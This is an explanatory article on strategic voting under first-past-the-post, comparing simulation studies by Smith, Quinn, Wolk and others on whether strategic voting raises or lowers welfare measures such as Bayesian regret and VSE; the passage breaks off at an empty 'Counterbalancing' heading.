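# Strategic voting and the welfare performance of first-past-the-post elections

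## Sincere votes, strategic votes and how election welfare is measured

In a first-past-the-post election, each voter chooses one candidate, and the candidate with the most votes wins, even without a majority. Political scientists call this plurality rule. Voters in Britain, Canada and India elect the lower house of their national parliament this way, with one seat per constituency, and most American elections also use it. When only two candidates stand, plurality rule is the same as majority voting, and voters have no reason to vote for anyone but the candidate they prefer. With three or more candidates, some voters can get a result they like better by voting for someone other than their favourite, and the result then depends on what voters believe about one another as well as what they want.

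Researchers disagree about whether strategic voting leaves voters better or worse off. Most of the evidence comes from computer simulations, in which the researcher invents the voters and so knows exactly how much each one likes each candidate. In one well-known set of simulations, strategic voting nearly doubles the welfare loss under plurality rule, while in several others it raises welfare. All of these results depend on how the simulation models a strategic voter's decision and how it measures the quality of the outcome.

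### Sincere and strategic votes

A sincere vote under plurality rule is a vote for the candidate the voter likes best. A strategic vote (often called "tactical" in Britain) is a vote for a less-liked candidate, cast because the voter thinks their favourite cannot win. Because people also desert their favourites for other reasons, such as protest, *Who votes more strategically?* (Eggers and Vivyan, 2019), a study of British general elections, uses a stricter test. It compares the result a voter can expect after a sincere vote with the result they can expect after the best insincere vote. A purely strategic voter casts the insincere vote when its expected result is better and otherwise votes sincerely. Strategic voters who support a leading candidate therefore usually vote sincerely.

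The frontrunners are the two candidates voters believe have a real chance of winning. In *On the Theory of Strategic Voting*, Myatt (2004) traces the idea of a wasted vote to Droop, who wrote in 1871 that electors usually discover "their votes will be thrown away" unless they choose between the two most popular candidates.

Voters who ignore this advice risk vote-splitting, the division of one group's votes among similar candidates, which lets a less widely liked candidate win. The standard example is the 1970 US Senate election in New York. *On the Theory of Strategic Voting* (Myatt, 2007), the published version of the same work, gives the figures. The conservative James Buckley won with 38.8% of the vote, while two liberals, Richard Ottinger and Charles Goodell, took 36.8% and 24.3%. Buckley led Ottinger by 116,958 votes, so about one in twelve of Goodell's voters could have changed the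 result by switching to Ottinger. Some of Goodell's supporters may already have switched, but not enough to defeat Buckley.

### What a strategic voter calculates

One vote changes the winner only if it makes or breaks a tie for first place. In a race between A, B and C, if A and B are tied for first, one more vote for A elects A when B might otherwise have won. A candidate's utility is a number for how good their victory would be for the voter, and the voter's gain is the difference in utility between A and B. In a tie between A and C, the gain is the difference in utility between those two.

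The chance that one vote makes or breaks a first-place tie between two given candidates is the pivot probability for that pair, written p(AB) for A and B. To find the expected gain from voting for A, the voter takes each rival in turn, multiplies the pivot probability by the utility difference, and adds up:

E(A) = p(AB) × [u(A) − u(B)] + p(AC) × [u(A) − u(C)]

E(B) = p(AB) × [u(B) − u(A)] + p(BC) × [u(B) − u(C)]

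E(C) = p(AC) × [u(C) − u(A)] + p(BC) × [u(C) − u(B)]

The vote goes to whichever candidate has the largest expected gain. Lehtinen (2008), in *The welfare consequences of strategic behaviour under approval and plurality voting*, programs simulated voters with these equations, which go back to work by McKelvey and Ordeshook in 1972. (If officials settle ties by lot, making or breaking a tie is worth only half the utility difference. The half applies to every term and makes no difference to the choice.)

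Consider a voter who likes B best, A second and C least. Putting E(A) above E(B) and collecting terms gives the condition for deserting B:

p(AC) × [u(A) − u(C)] > 2 × p(AB) × [u(B) − u(A)] + p(BC) × [u(B) − u(C)]

The left side is what the voter stands to gain by helping A against C, and the right side is what the voter stands to lose by leaving B. The 2 appears because moving a vote from B to A changes the margin between them by two. For example, if the voter's utilities are 1 for B, 0.8 for A and 0 for C, and a tie between A and B is as likely as one between B and C, the voter should switch to A when a tie between A and C is more than 1.75 times as likely as either of the others. If the utility of A is instead 0.1, so that the voter barely prefers A to C, the tie between A and C has to be more than 28 times as likely. Whether voters switch therefore depends on how strongly they prefer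 one candidate to another, as well as on how they rank the candidates.

### Why only relative chances matter

An obvious objection to this calculation is that it multiplies by the probability that a single vote decides the election, which is close to zero in a large election. In *Range voting*, Smith (2000) calculates this probability for a race between two candidates with a million voters. If every voter tosses a fair coin, the probability that one vote matters is about 1 in 1,671. If the coin is biased 51 to 49, it drops to about 10 to the power of minus 90.

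This is a serious difficulty for the decision whether to vote at all. The usual condition, as given in *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (2025), is that a person votes if the pivot probability times the personal benefit, plus the value of doing a civic duty, is at least the cost of voting. When the pivot probability is near zero, the value of duty must cover nearly all of that cost. But the absolute size of the probabilities doesn't affect the choice of someone already in the polling booth. Dividing all three probabilities by a billion divides all three expected gains by a billion, so the largest gain is still the largest. The voter with the 1.75 threshold needs to know only how likely one tie is compared with another.

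Those comparisons usually favour the two leaders. In *Measuring 'closeness' in 3-candidate elections*, Kselman, Niou and Wang (2020) require any sensible measure of closeness to treat a first-place tie between the top two as more likely than any first-place tie involving the third candidate. Simple gaps can mislead. If the candidates' chances of winning are 60%, 30% and 10%, the gap between second and third is smaller than the gap between first and second, but second and third can tie for first place only if the leader's support collapses.

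A tie between the two leaders is more likely than a tie involving a trailing candidate, but how much more likely depends on how much voters know about the candidates' support. Smith treats each vote as an independent draw with fixed and known odds. Pivot probabilities then shrink exponentially as the electorate grows, and much faster for pairs that include a trailing candidate. On that model, a voter who thinks a minor candidate a million times better than either frontrunner, and who barely prefers one frontrunner to the other, should still vote for the preferred frontrunner. If voters are instead unsure how much support each candidate has, the probabilities fall only in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of voters. *Altruism and Voting* draws the same contrast in a model of turnout. Myatt shows that, in strategic voting under this uncertainty, the pivot probabilities vanish in a large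 electorate but their ratio settles at a finite value. Some supporters of a trailing candidate then have good reason to switch, while others, with stronger preferences or different information, have good reason to stay.

Many simulations take the first of these cases and replace the calculation with a rule of thumb, under which each voter picks whichever of the two frontrunners they prefer. The expected-gain rule reduces to this when a tie between the frontrunners is overwhelmingly more likely than any other tie. The rule of thumb is easy to program and to follow by hand.

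### The same rule in two elections

Two invented elections, each with 100 voters, illustrate the possible effects of the frontrunner rule. Each row of the tables except the last gives the utilities of one group of voters, and the last row sums them over all voters.

| Election one | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 voters | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 25 voters | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| 40 voters | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 |
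| Total utility | 63 | 65 | 40 |

If everyone votes sincerely, C wins with 40 votes against 35 for A and 25 for B. As in New York in 1970, the 60 voters who regard C as the worst possible winner lose because they split between two candidates whom they like almost equally. If everyone instead follows the frontrunner rule, with A and C as the frontrunners, B's 25 supporters switch to A, who wins by 60 to 40. Total utility rises from 40 to 63. Electing B, the best candidate, would have produced 65, so strategic voting recovers 23 of the 25 points that sincere voting lost.

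| Election two | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 voters | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 30 voters | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 25 voters | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Total utility | 52.5 | 78 | 43 |

Sincere voting works well here. M wins with 45 votes and has by far the highest total utility, 78, because the other two groups both find M acceptable. Now suppose voters believe that only L and R can win. M's 45 supporters slightly prefer L to R, so under the rule they vote for L, who wins by 75 to 25. Total utility falls from 78 to 52.5.

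Voters behave the same way in both elections. Under the frontrunner rule, a plurality election with any number of candidates becomes a majority vote between two of them, so the result depends on which two voters see as the frontrunners. In election one, any pair of frontrunners gives a better result than sincere voting, and if B is one of them, B wins against either A or C. In election two, M wins against either opponent, and strategic voting does harm only if voters leave M out of the leading pair.

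Once voters hold this mistaken belief, the result gives them no reason to drop it, even though M has more first preferences than anyone else and an honest poll would show it. M receives no votes, L and R finish first and second, and none of M's 45 supporters could have changed the outcome alone. *A Theory of Voting Equilibria* (Myerson and Weber, 1993) uses the term voting equilibrium for a situation in which people vote according to their preferences and their beliefs about who is in contention, and the result matches those beliefs. Election two has both this bad equilibrium and a good one, in which M is among the frontrunners.

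### Measuring how good a result is

All the welfare measures in this literature are based on adding up voters' utilities, as the tables do. This assumes that one person's 0.8 means roughly the same as another's. The voting decision does not require that assumption, because a voter compares only his or her own utilities and would vote the same way if they were all doubled.

Bayesian regret is the average shortfall in total utility between the best available candidate and the actual winner, so it is zero if the best candidate always wins. *Bayesian Regret for Dummies* describes it as "expected avoidable human unhappiness". Researchers estimate it by simulating elections. A computer generates each voter's utility for each candidate, turns the utilities into ballots using an assumption about how voters behave, counts the ballots and records the shortfall, then repeats this many thousands of times.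 Smith ran at least 666,666 simulated elections for each combination of settings.

A regret figure means little alone, because its size depends on the number of voters and on the scale of the utilities. Voter Satisfaction Efficiency (VSE) puts it on a fixed scale:

VSE = 1 − (Bayesian regret of the voting rule ÷ Bayesian regret of a random winner)

A rule that always elects the best candidate scores 100%. Picking the winner at random scores 0%, and a rule that does worse than that has a negative score. Some authors call the same quantity social utility efficiency, and *Election Simulator 3000*, an open-source simulation library, treats the two names as equivalent.

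Utilitarian efficiency, the measure that Lehtinen reports, is the percentage of simulated elections in which the candidate with the highest total utility wins. Any other winner lowers the percentage by the same amount, whether their total utility is slightly or far below the highest.

To illustrate the difference, suppose the two invented elections are the only kinds that occur and are equally common, and that voters hold the beliefs described above (A and C in the first, L and R in the second).

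| | Sincere voting | Strategic voting | Random winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortfall in election one | 25 | 2 | 9 |
| Shortfall in election two | 0 | 25.5 | 20.2 |
| Bayesian regret | 12.5 | 13.75 | 14.6 |
| VSE | 14% | 6% | 0% |
| Utilitarian efficiency | 50% | 0% | 33% |

Sincere voting does better on every measure, although all the scores are poor because each election was built to go badly under one kind of behaviour. If elections of the first kind instead make up 60% of the total, the ranking on regret and VSE reverses. The regret of sincere voting rises to 15 and that of strategic voting falls to 11.4, which gives a VSE of about −11% for sincere voting and 15% for strategic voting. Sincere voting still leads on utilitarian efficiency, by 40% to 0%, because electing A, who is only two points short of the best candidate, does not raise strategic voting's score on that measure. Whether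 a simulation favours strategic voting can therefore depend on both the mix of elections its model produces and the welfare measure its author chooses.

Many studies also use the standard of the Condorcet winner, a candidate who would beat every other candidate in a two-way majority vote. In election one this is B, who beats A by 65 to 35 and C by 60 to 40 despite having the fewest first preferences. In election two it is M. Both candidates also have the highest total utility in their elections, but the two standards can give different results because a majority with a mild preference outvotes a minority with a strong one.

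Smith's results for two-candidate races, where strategy plays no part, show roughly how much this matters. With 20 voters and random utilities, majority voting has a regret of 0.142 and a random winner 0.729, which gives majority voting a VSE of about 81%. The remaining 19% is lost entirely because majority voting counts every vote equally, regardless of how much each voter cares about the result.

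The mix of elections depends on the model electorate, and the two most common models are the impartial culture and the spatial model. In an impartial culture, each voter's preferences are drawn at random, independently of everyone else's and with no candidate favoured. In a spatial model, voters and candidates have positions on one or more issues, and voters prefer the candidates nearer to them. An impartial culture has no natural centrist and tends to produce close contests, while a spatial model gives an advantage to candidates near the middle. How well either model resembles a real electorate also affects the results.

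### Why no voting rule removes the problem

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that no acceptable voting rule removes every incentive to vote strategically. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to any rule that picks a single winner from voters' rankings without using chance, and under which at least three candidates can win. Under such a rule, either one voter is a dictator, whose favourite always wins, or a voter can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking.

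Changing the form of the ballot does not help, because Gibbard's version of the theorem covers every kind of ballot. It shows that no non-dictatorial method always gives each voter a ballot that is best whatever the others do. Under approval voting, where voters approve as many candidates as they like and the most approved wins, voters never have to abandon a favourite. They must still decide whether to approve a second choice as well, and in Lehtinen's model that decision depends on the same pivot probabilities as the decision to desert a favourite under plurality rule.

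The theorem shows only that opportunities for strategic voting exist, not how often they arise, how many voters act on them, or whether the result is worse when voters do. Voting rules can differ greatly in all three respects.

Choosing winners partly by chance can remove the incentive to vote strategically, but with some loss of welfare. Smith tested two lotteries in which voting honestly is always a voter's best strategy. In the first, officials draw two candidates at random and hold a majority vote between them. In the second, they draw one voter at random and elect that voter's favourite. In simulated elections with five candidates, 20 voters and random utilities, Smith's regret figures convert to a VSE of about 39% for the first lottery and 22% for the second.

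## The case that strategic voting makes plurality much worse

The best-known evidence that strategic voting harms plurality elections comes from the simulations in Smith's *Range voting*. In the two settings that Smith and others quote most often, plurality has a VSE of 68% and 62% with sincere voters and 39% with strategic ones. A majority vote between two randomly drawn candidates also scores 39%. The scores match because Smith's strategic voters in effect take part in such a vote.

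### One simulated election

In the setting with 20 voters, five candidates and random utilities, the program draws 100 random numbers between 0 and 1, one for each voter's utility for each candidate. The voters cast their ballots, and the program records how far the winner's total utility falls short of the best candidate's. Smith averaged this shortfall over four million such elections.

Regret here is summed over all 20 voters, so a regret of 0.9 is a loss of about 0.045 per voter on a scale from 0 to 1. These losses are small because the voters' independent random opinions largely cancel out, leaving the five candidates with fairly similar totals.

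Smith simulated elections with 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 voters, two to five candidates, and six ways of generating utilities, for 144 combinations in all. One of the six is the random draw just described. Four others give every voter and candidate a position between −1 and 1 on one, two, three or four issues. The program multiplies the voter's position on each issue by the candidate's, sums the products, and adds a random number between −1 and 1. With two issues, a voter at 0.5 and −0.2 gets 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.32 from a candidate at 0.8 and 0.4, before the random number is added. The sixth draws utilities from a bell curve, which the issue model approaches as the number of issues grows.

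Smith's voters prefer candidates who take strong positions on their side, whereas voters in the usual spatial model prefer candidates whose positions are close to their own. A candidate at zero on every issue appeals to voters only through the random number, so moderates have no built-in advantage.

### How the strategic voters choose

Smith's strategic voters follow the frontrunner rule, and the frontrunners are always candidates 1 and 2, whatever the other candidates are like.

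These voters are meant to respond to a pre-election poll, which *Bayesian Regret for Dummies* suggests could be taken from a random subsample of voters. For the main simulations, Smith simply assumed that the poll had put candidate 1 first and candidate 2 second. The justification is that the utilities favour no candidate, so a poll is equally likely to produce any order. That holds over millions of elections, but in any single election a poll of the actual voters would tend to put popular candidates first, and candidates 1 and 2 are on average no more popular than the rest. Jameson Quinn, who wrote a later simulation, called the choice of frontrunners arbitrary in *Voter Satisfaction Efficiency*, an online discussion started by Kearns (2017). Smith replied that Quinn's changes sounded like improvements.

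### The results for plurality

The two settings that Smith and others usually quote both have five candidates. The table gives the regret figures and converts them to VSE.

| | 20 voters, random utilities | 50 voters, two issues |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, sincere voters | 0.486 | 0.379 |
| Regret, strategic voters | 0.915 | 0.611 |
| Regret, random winner | 1.502 | 1.005 |
| VSE, sincere voters | 1 − 0.486 ÷ 1.502 = 68% | 1 − 0.379 ÷ 1.005 = 62% |
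| VSE, strategic voters | 1 − 0.915 ÷ 1.502 = 39% | 1 − 0.611 ÷ 1.005 = 39% |

Shentrup made the same conversion in *Range voting produces the highest voter satisfaction index* and got the same results. The claim that strategic voting nearly doubles the welfare loss holds for random utilities, where regret rises by 88%. With two issues, regret rises by 61%, still a large increase.

Strategic plurality beats picking a winner at random, but not by much. In these two settings, a random winner causes about three times as much regret as plurality with sincere voters, but only about 1.6 times as much as plurality with strategic voters. The Center for Range Voting, an advocacy group that Smith co-founded, uses this comparison to estimate how much democracy is worth. The group's *Why range voting is "uniquely best" among all common proposals* assumes that monarchs were on average at least as good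 as a random candidate, and estimates the gain from replacing monarchy with strategic plurality at a factor of about 1.6.

### How far the results vary

The harm grows with the number of candidates. These VSE figures come from the two full tables of regrets in Smith's paper.

| Candidates | Random utilities, sincere | Random utilities, strategic | Two issues, sincere | Two issues, strategic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
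| 2 | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| 3 | 76% | 54% | 71% | 54% |
| 4 | 72% | 44% | 66% | 44% |
| 5 | 68% | 39% | 62% | 39% |

The number of voters makes less difference. With four candidates and random utilities, strategic voting multiplies regret by 2.03 when there are 5 voters and by 1.85 when there are 200.

How well informed voters are matters far more. The political scientist Steven Brams doubted that the results would hold for badly informed voters, so Smith reran the 200-voter elections with random errors in the utilities that voters act on. At the higher of two error levels, the errors are typically larger than the real differences between candidates. At that level, with random utilities and five candidates, regret is 3.86 for sincere voters, 4.22 for strategic voters and 4.75 for a random winner, which gives VSEs of 19% and 11%. Strategic voting still raises regret, but by only 9%, because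 sincere votes are now a poor guide to who the best candidate is.

Smith gives different numbers of settings in different places. The original paper and the Center for Range Voting's page *Bayesian Regret for Dummies* give 144. A later version of that page gives 720, as does Smith's 2009 lecture to the Public Choice Society, *Range Voting and Best Voting Systems*. The larger number may come from multiplying 144 by the paper's five ignorance settings (no errors, plus two error levels in each of two models), but the paper describes the tests with errors only for 200 voters, which would bring the total to 240. Either count overstates the evidence on strategic voting, because 36 of the original 144 settings have only two candidates, and strategy cannot matter in them.

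### Poundstone's chart

William Poundstone brought these results to a wider audience in *Gaming the Vote*, a popular book about voting systems. In a summary reprinted in the Center for Range Voting's *Bayesian Regrets shown graphically*, he points to "the surprising value of honesty". He writes that every voting system in the simulations produced less regret when voters were honest, and that in most cases the improvement was dramatic. The impression that plurality performs much better without tactical voting comes mainly from Smith's figures and Poundstone's reading of them.

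Each voting system has a bar in the accompanying chart, running from its regret when everyone votes honestly (left end) to its regret when everyone votes strategically (right end). Poundstone chose the setting with 200 voters, five candidates and two issues because he thought it the most realistic. It had the most voters and candidates, and he suspected that two issues came closer to American politics than the alternatives. He raised the possibility that he was cherry-picking, but answered that nearly all the other settings would produce a very similar chart. His choice probably does not exaggerate the harm to plurality, since in Smith's two full tables strategic voting adds less to regret with two issues than with random utilities.

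Each bar has only two known points, because Smith's original simulations covered only electorates in which everyone was sincere or everyone was strategic. The Center for Election Science's *Tactical Voting Basics*, which reprints the chart, nonetheless describes it as showing regret as a function of the share of tactical voters. Regret in a mixed electorate does not necessarily fall between the two points. In a 2006 study of elections with a left, a middle and a right candidate, Smith found that range voting worked better when half the voters were honest and half strategic than when all were honest or all were strategic.

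### Why the loss is so large

With 20 voters, five candidates and random utilities, Smith's figures for two-candidate elections imply that about 84% of the regret of strategic plurality comes from ruling out three candidates before anyone votes. The best of the five candidates is on average 1.502 better than a random one, while the better of two random candidates is only 0.729 better. If voters always elected the better of two arbitrary frontrunners, regret would therefore be 1.502 − 0.729 = 0.773, already well above the 0.486 of sincere plurality. Majority voting sometimes picks the worse of the two, which adds another 0.142 and brings the total to 0.915, the regret of strategic plurality.

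This calculation also explains why strategic plurality scores 39% in both settings. When the frontrunners are arbitrary, the score depends mostly on the number of candidates and hardly at all on how their supporters are spread.

In the 2009 lecture, Smith gave exact results for three candidates and a very large electorate, with utilities drawn from a bell curve. Regret is 0.846 for a random winner, 0.226 for sincere plurality and 0.282 for an infallible choice between two given frontrunners, so even perfect judgement about the two does not make up for ignoring the third. Sincere plurality and the infallible choice elect the wrong candidate about equally often (34.0% and 33.3% of the time), but the mistakes of sincere plurality are less harmful. A candidate who wins on first preferences usually has a good deal of support, whereas a candidate excluded by the frontrunner rule may be far better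 than both of the others. As the number of candidates grows, the regret of strategic plurality approaches that of a random winner.

The argument behind these numbers is that strategic ballots reveal less about voters' preferences. A sincere plurality ballot is crude, but it shows which of the five candidates the voter likes best. A ballot under the frontrunner rule shows only which of the two frontrunners the voter prefers, whatever the voter thinks of the other three. If candidate 3 were every voter's favourite but not a frontrunner, sincere voting would elect candidate 3 unanimously, while strategic voting would give candidate 3 no votes.

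Under these conditions, a candidate's quality helps only if voters think the candidate can win. Smith argues in the lecture that money matters so much in plurality elections because convincing voters that a campaign can win costs much more than explaining a policy. The official results may also understate an outsider's support. Ralph Nader received 0.38% of the vote in the 2004 US presidential election, but in an exit poll that Smith reports, 21% of the 656 people who filled in an approval ballot approved of him. The gap does not measure strategic voting, because voters can approve of a candidate without preferring him to all others. But if voters judge who can win partly by past results, a low total gives them a reason to pass over the same candidate next time. Smith's regret figures leave out any such effect, because each simulated election has new voters and new candidates.

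## The case that strategic voting repairs vote-splitting

Smith's strategic voters do badly because they choose between two candidates picked without regard to anyone's preferences. Other simulations keep the same kind of voter but take the frontrunners from an honest poll, and there strategic voting improves plurality. The conference paper *Vote with your head* makes the general point that sincere voting under plurality often lets an unpopular leader win, and that more strategic voting might prevent this.

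### How strategic voting imitates a runoff

In a runoff system, everyone votes once, the top two candidates advance, and everyone votes again. When strategic voters rely on an honest poll, the poll serves as the first round and the election as the second. *Simplified VSE graph* (Quinn, 2017) described strategic approval voting as "essentially approval with runoffs", and the same reasoning applies to plurality.

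This changes Smith's argument about information, because the poll has already collected the voters' first preferences. A ballot cast under the frontrunner rule shows only which of two candidates the voter prefers, but the poll and the ballots together contain more information than sincere ballots alone. *Should I vote for an independent candidate?*, an amateur programmer's account of a voting simulation, makes a similar point. A plurality ballot can record only one fact about the voter's opinions, and if the contest will come down to two candidates, the most useful fact is which of them the voter prefers.

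If an accurate poll asks people to name their favourite, the candidate who would win a sincere election leads the poll. When everyone then follows the frontrunner rule, that candidate wins unless a majority prefers the runner-up, in which case the runner-up wins. A candidate who would lose a two-way vote against every rival therefore cannot win, although such a candidate can win a sincere election.

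In the introduction's first invented election, C is such a candidate, and an accurate poll leads B's supporters to switch to A. In the second, an accurate poll shows M and L in front, and M still wins.

Strategic voting can repair vote-splitting even if only some voters are strategic. C leads A by five votes in election one, so A wins if six of B's 25 supporters switch to A. But if only one side votes strategically, the candidate a majority prefers can lose. Suppose 55 of 100 voters prefer the poll leader to the runner-up, but 15 of them vote sincerely for minor candidates. If the other 45 voters all vote for the runner-up, the runner-up wins by 45 to 40.

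### Quinn's simulation

In 2017 Jameson Quinn, then finishing a doctorate in statistics at Harvard, published a simulation based on honest polls and documented it for the Center for Election Science. In each simulated election, voters and candidates have positions on many issues, some much more important than others, and voters like candidates less the further apart their positions are. The issues fall into groups, which one might think of as social, economic and foreign policy. Within each group, voters belong to clusters with similar views, and some clusters care more about those issues than others do. Two voters in the same cluster on social issues may be far apart on foreign policy.

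The program then runs an honest poll among six candidates and adds a random error to each candidate's total. The typical size of the error is the standard deviation of the six totals. The two candidates with the highest adjusted totals become the frontrunners. Quinn reports that they are usually the true leaders, and that otherwise they usually come from the true top three. Each strategic voter then votes for whichever frontrunner they prefer, and each honest voter votes for their favourite candidate.

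These errors are large. In election two, the standard deviation of the totals is about 8.5 votes, and M, who leads by 15, would drop out of the top two in roughly one poll in fifty. Errors can also help. In election one, they would put B in the top two in about 15% of polls, and B would then win. If the two elections were equally common, strategic voters guided by such polls would achieve a VSE of about 92%, compared with 14% for sincere voters and 6% for strategic voters with the mistaken beliefs described in the introduction. The example favors strategic voting because the Condorcet winner is also the best candidate in both elections.

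Quinn simulated electorates that were all honest, all strategic or mixed, and some in which only the runner-up's supporters were strategic. Quinn considered this last case unlikely, because the leader's supporters would probably retaliate, but worth testing, because the hope of winning tempts people to try it. Equal Vote, an American group that campaigns for a different voting rule, reports on its page *Election Accuracy* that plurality's VSE ranged from 71% to 86%. The group adds in *gaming the vote* that plurality produced better results when voters were strategic.

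Making every voter strategic therefore gains at most 15 points. That cuts regret by about half at best, whereas strategic voting nearly doubled regret in Smith's simulations. Quinn's lowest plurality score, 71%, is only a little above Smith's 62% and 68% for sincere voters but far above his 39% for strategic ones, so their results differ mainly for strategic voters. Smith objects that fame, money and party labels create real frontrunners, so an honest poll is the wrong model.

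Equal Vote describes the VSE range as the share of elections in which plurality delivers the correct outcome, but that share is a different measure, utilitarian efficiency. The average improvement includes many elections that needed no repair, because sincere plurality voting already elected the Condorcet winner in almost half of Quinn's elections.

The result contradicted Quinn's circle of voting reformers, who, Quinn wrote, had all thought for 15 years that strategy could only make things worse. When every voter was strategic, plurality even did better than instant-runoff voting. Quinn attributed this to the strategy programmed for instant-runoff voting, which works for a lone strategist but tends to elect a weak candidate when everyone uses it.

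### Voters who weigh each candidate's chances

Quinn's 2017 voters ignore everyone except the two frontrunners. Wolk, Quinn and Ogren (2023), in *STAR Voting, equality of voice, and voter satisfaction*, gave voters a more careful rule. Each voter uses a poll to estimate every candidate's chance of winning, then works out the average utility to expect from the election, weighting each candidate by that chance. The voter scores each candidate as follows and votes for the highest:

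score = chance of winning × (utility − expected utility of the election)

This turns out to be the expected-gain calculation from the introduction in another form. Because the chances add up to one, the score for A in a three-candidate race can be rewritten as:

score(A) = P(A) × P(B) × [u(A) − u(B)] + P(A) × P(C) × [u(A) − u(C)]

Here P(A) is A's chance of winning. The formula is the same as E(A), except that it replaces the pivot probability of each pair of candidates with the product of their chances of winning.

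The voter from the introduction has utilities of 1 for B, 0.8 for A and 0 for C. If A and C are equally likely to win, this voter switches to A when B's chance of winning is below 22%. If the utility of A were only 0.1, the voter would switch only when B's chance was below 1.8%. Quinn's earlier voters would have switched in both cases as soon as B fell out of the top two.

Wolk and colleagues simulated 10,000 electorates with six candidates, using 5,001 voters per electorate for the main comparison of voting rules and 101 for the tests of strategy. To test whether voters benefited from taking candidates' chances into account, they took a group who preferred one randomly chosen candidate to another and had them start voting this way one at a time, beginning with those who had most to gain. When the winner changed, they recorded whether the voter who tipped the result was better off.

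Under every voting rule where voters benefited from considering candidates' chances, doing so also raised VSE. Plurality was one of these rules, so the strategy that helps individual voters under plurality also produces better winners for the electorate. But under instant-runoff voting, honest voting served individuals better than the strategy tested.

The result seems to hold under other settings. Wolk and colleagues ran further sets of 4,000 elections with three, nine and twelve candidates, with an impartial culture, and with spatial models of two and three equally important issues, and they describe the results as broadly similar. The results were also similar when they replaced the standard polling error of 5% of the electorate (a margin of error of about ten percentage points) with perfectly accurate polls.

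The simulated polls could have given strategic voting an unfair advantage, because they ask people which candidates they approve of, and an approval poll can reveal a broadly acceptable candidate whom few people put first. How much it reveals depends on the approval threshold. The main text sets this 70% of the way from a voter's average candidate to the favourite, while the appendix sets it 70% of the way from the worst candidate to the favourite. In election one, the higher threshold in the main text produces the same totals as a poll of favourites, with C and A in front. The lower threshold in the appendix puts A and B level on 60 approvals, with C on 40, and a contest between A and B elects B, the best candidate. Wolk and colleagues also tried a threshold of 99%, which made almost everyone name only a favourite, and found broadly similar results, so the improvement does not come just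 from giving strategic voters a better poll.

Sara Wolk is the executive director of the Equal Vote Coalition, and Quinn joined its board in 2020. The coalition campaigns for STAR voting, one of the rules in the comparison. Under STAR, voters score each candidate from zero to five, and the two candidates with the highest totals go into an automatic runoff on the same ballots. These ties are a reason for caution about the ranking of STAR against other rules. They matter less for the finding on plurality, because a group that wants to replace plurality has little to gain from showing that strategic voters improve it.

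### Other simulations

*Should I vote for an independent candidate?* describes a simulation in which strategic voting served the electorate better than honest voting. Its programmer had expected honest voting to do best. The simulation covers 100,000 elections with 1,000 voters each. Voters differ on two issues, one of them broader and somewhat polarised, and a primary cuts the field from seven candidates to four. With honest voters, the winner was on average closer in quality to a random candidate than to the best one, which means a VSE below 50%. Strategic voting brought the results more than twice as close to the ideal. The programmer does not consider the model very realistic but reports similar results with many other settings.

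Honest plurality does much worse here than in Quinn's simulation, where it scored at least 71%, so strategic voting has more room to improve the result. The programmer attributes the improvement mainly to removing vote-splitting when an honest poll picks the two leaders well.

Ram Hardy reached a similar conclusion in *Strategic Voting and Utilitarian Outcomes*, a study presented at a conference in 2025. Hardy separates two kinds of strategy. Type A voters abandon a favourite with poor prospects to help their second choice, which is strategic voting in the sense used here. Type B voters manipulate their ballots to help their favourite win, for example by ranking a strong rival last. Type A voting raised the utilitarian efficiency of plurality by up to 20%. Type B voting moved results further from the utilitarian ideal, especially under the Borda count, a rule that awards points according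 to each voter's ranking.

Hardy's abstract does not specify whether the 20% is relative or in percentage points. From a starting point of 60%, a 20% relative gain would raise utilitarian efficiency to 72%, while a 20-point gain would raise it to 80%. "Up to" means this is the largest gain across the scenarios, so the typical gain is smaller.

If these results are right, simulations that leave out strategic voting can mislead. *Electoral Systems Simulator* (2026), an open framework for comparing electoral systems, has every voter choose the nearest candidate and describes its results as the best case for each system, but for plurality, honest voting would be closer to the worst case.

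### When the poll leaders are the wrong pair

A contest between two frontrunners can improve on the sincere result only if at least one of them is better than the sincere winner. When the sincere winner is already the best candidate, strategic voting can only match or worsen the result, and it worsens it in the rare cases where polls leave M out of the top two.

When the best candidate comes third in first preferences, strategic voting recovers only part of the loss. B's supporters can stop C from winning election one, but unless the poll is wrong, they do it by electing A. Centrists are especially likely to be in B's position, because rivals on both sides take first preferences from them, even when the centrist would beat either rival alone. In *A voting theory primer for rationalists* (2018), Quinn argues that plurality has a second problem, since vote-splitting destabilises the major parties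 when voters are honest, while strategic voting makes those parties' position unassailable. VSE does not measure the harm from this entrenchment, because it takes the list of candidates as given and ignores how the voting rule affects who decides to stand.

Voters also need to know something about one another before they can coordinate. Emery and Wilson, in *Iterated Regret Minimization in Voting Games* (2014), studied voters who know almost nothing about other people's preferences and try to limit how much they could regret their vote. Under plurality, the result is the same as if these voters had voted sincerely. As far as such a voter knows, their favourite and least favourite candidates might be tied, and deserting the favourite could then elect the least favourite, the outcome they would regret most. Emery and Wilson conclude that widespread strategic voting may be good for society,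 but only if voters are well enough informed about each other.

Even a perfect poll does not guarantee an improvement. In this third invented election, the poll leaders are S and R.

| Election three | S | R | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 voters | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 35 voters | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 voters | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Total utility | 83 | 47 | 20 |

S wins a sincere election with 45 votes and is by far the best candidate. Under the frontrunner rule, T's 20 supporters switch to R, whom they slightly prefer to S, and R wins by 55 to 45. Total utility falls from 83 to 47 because a majority with mostly mild preferences has outvoted a minority with strong ones. The more careful rule of Wolk and colleagues can avoid this. If S and R are equally likely to win, T's supporters switch only when T's chance of winning is below about 4%. Above that level, they care too little about the choice between S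 and R to abandon T, so S wins.

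## The case that strategic votes carry information about how strongly people care

Under the more careful strategic rule, the result of election three depends on how strongly T's supporters care about the choice between S and R. Aki Lehtinen, a philosopher who did this work at the University of Helsinki, used the same effect to defend strategic voting in general. Voters can't mark the strength of their preferences on a plurality ballot. But they are more willing to abandon a favourite when they like their second choice nearly as much, so the number of strategic votes a candidate attracts depends on how much people like that candidate.

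### Counterbalancing

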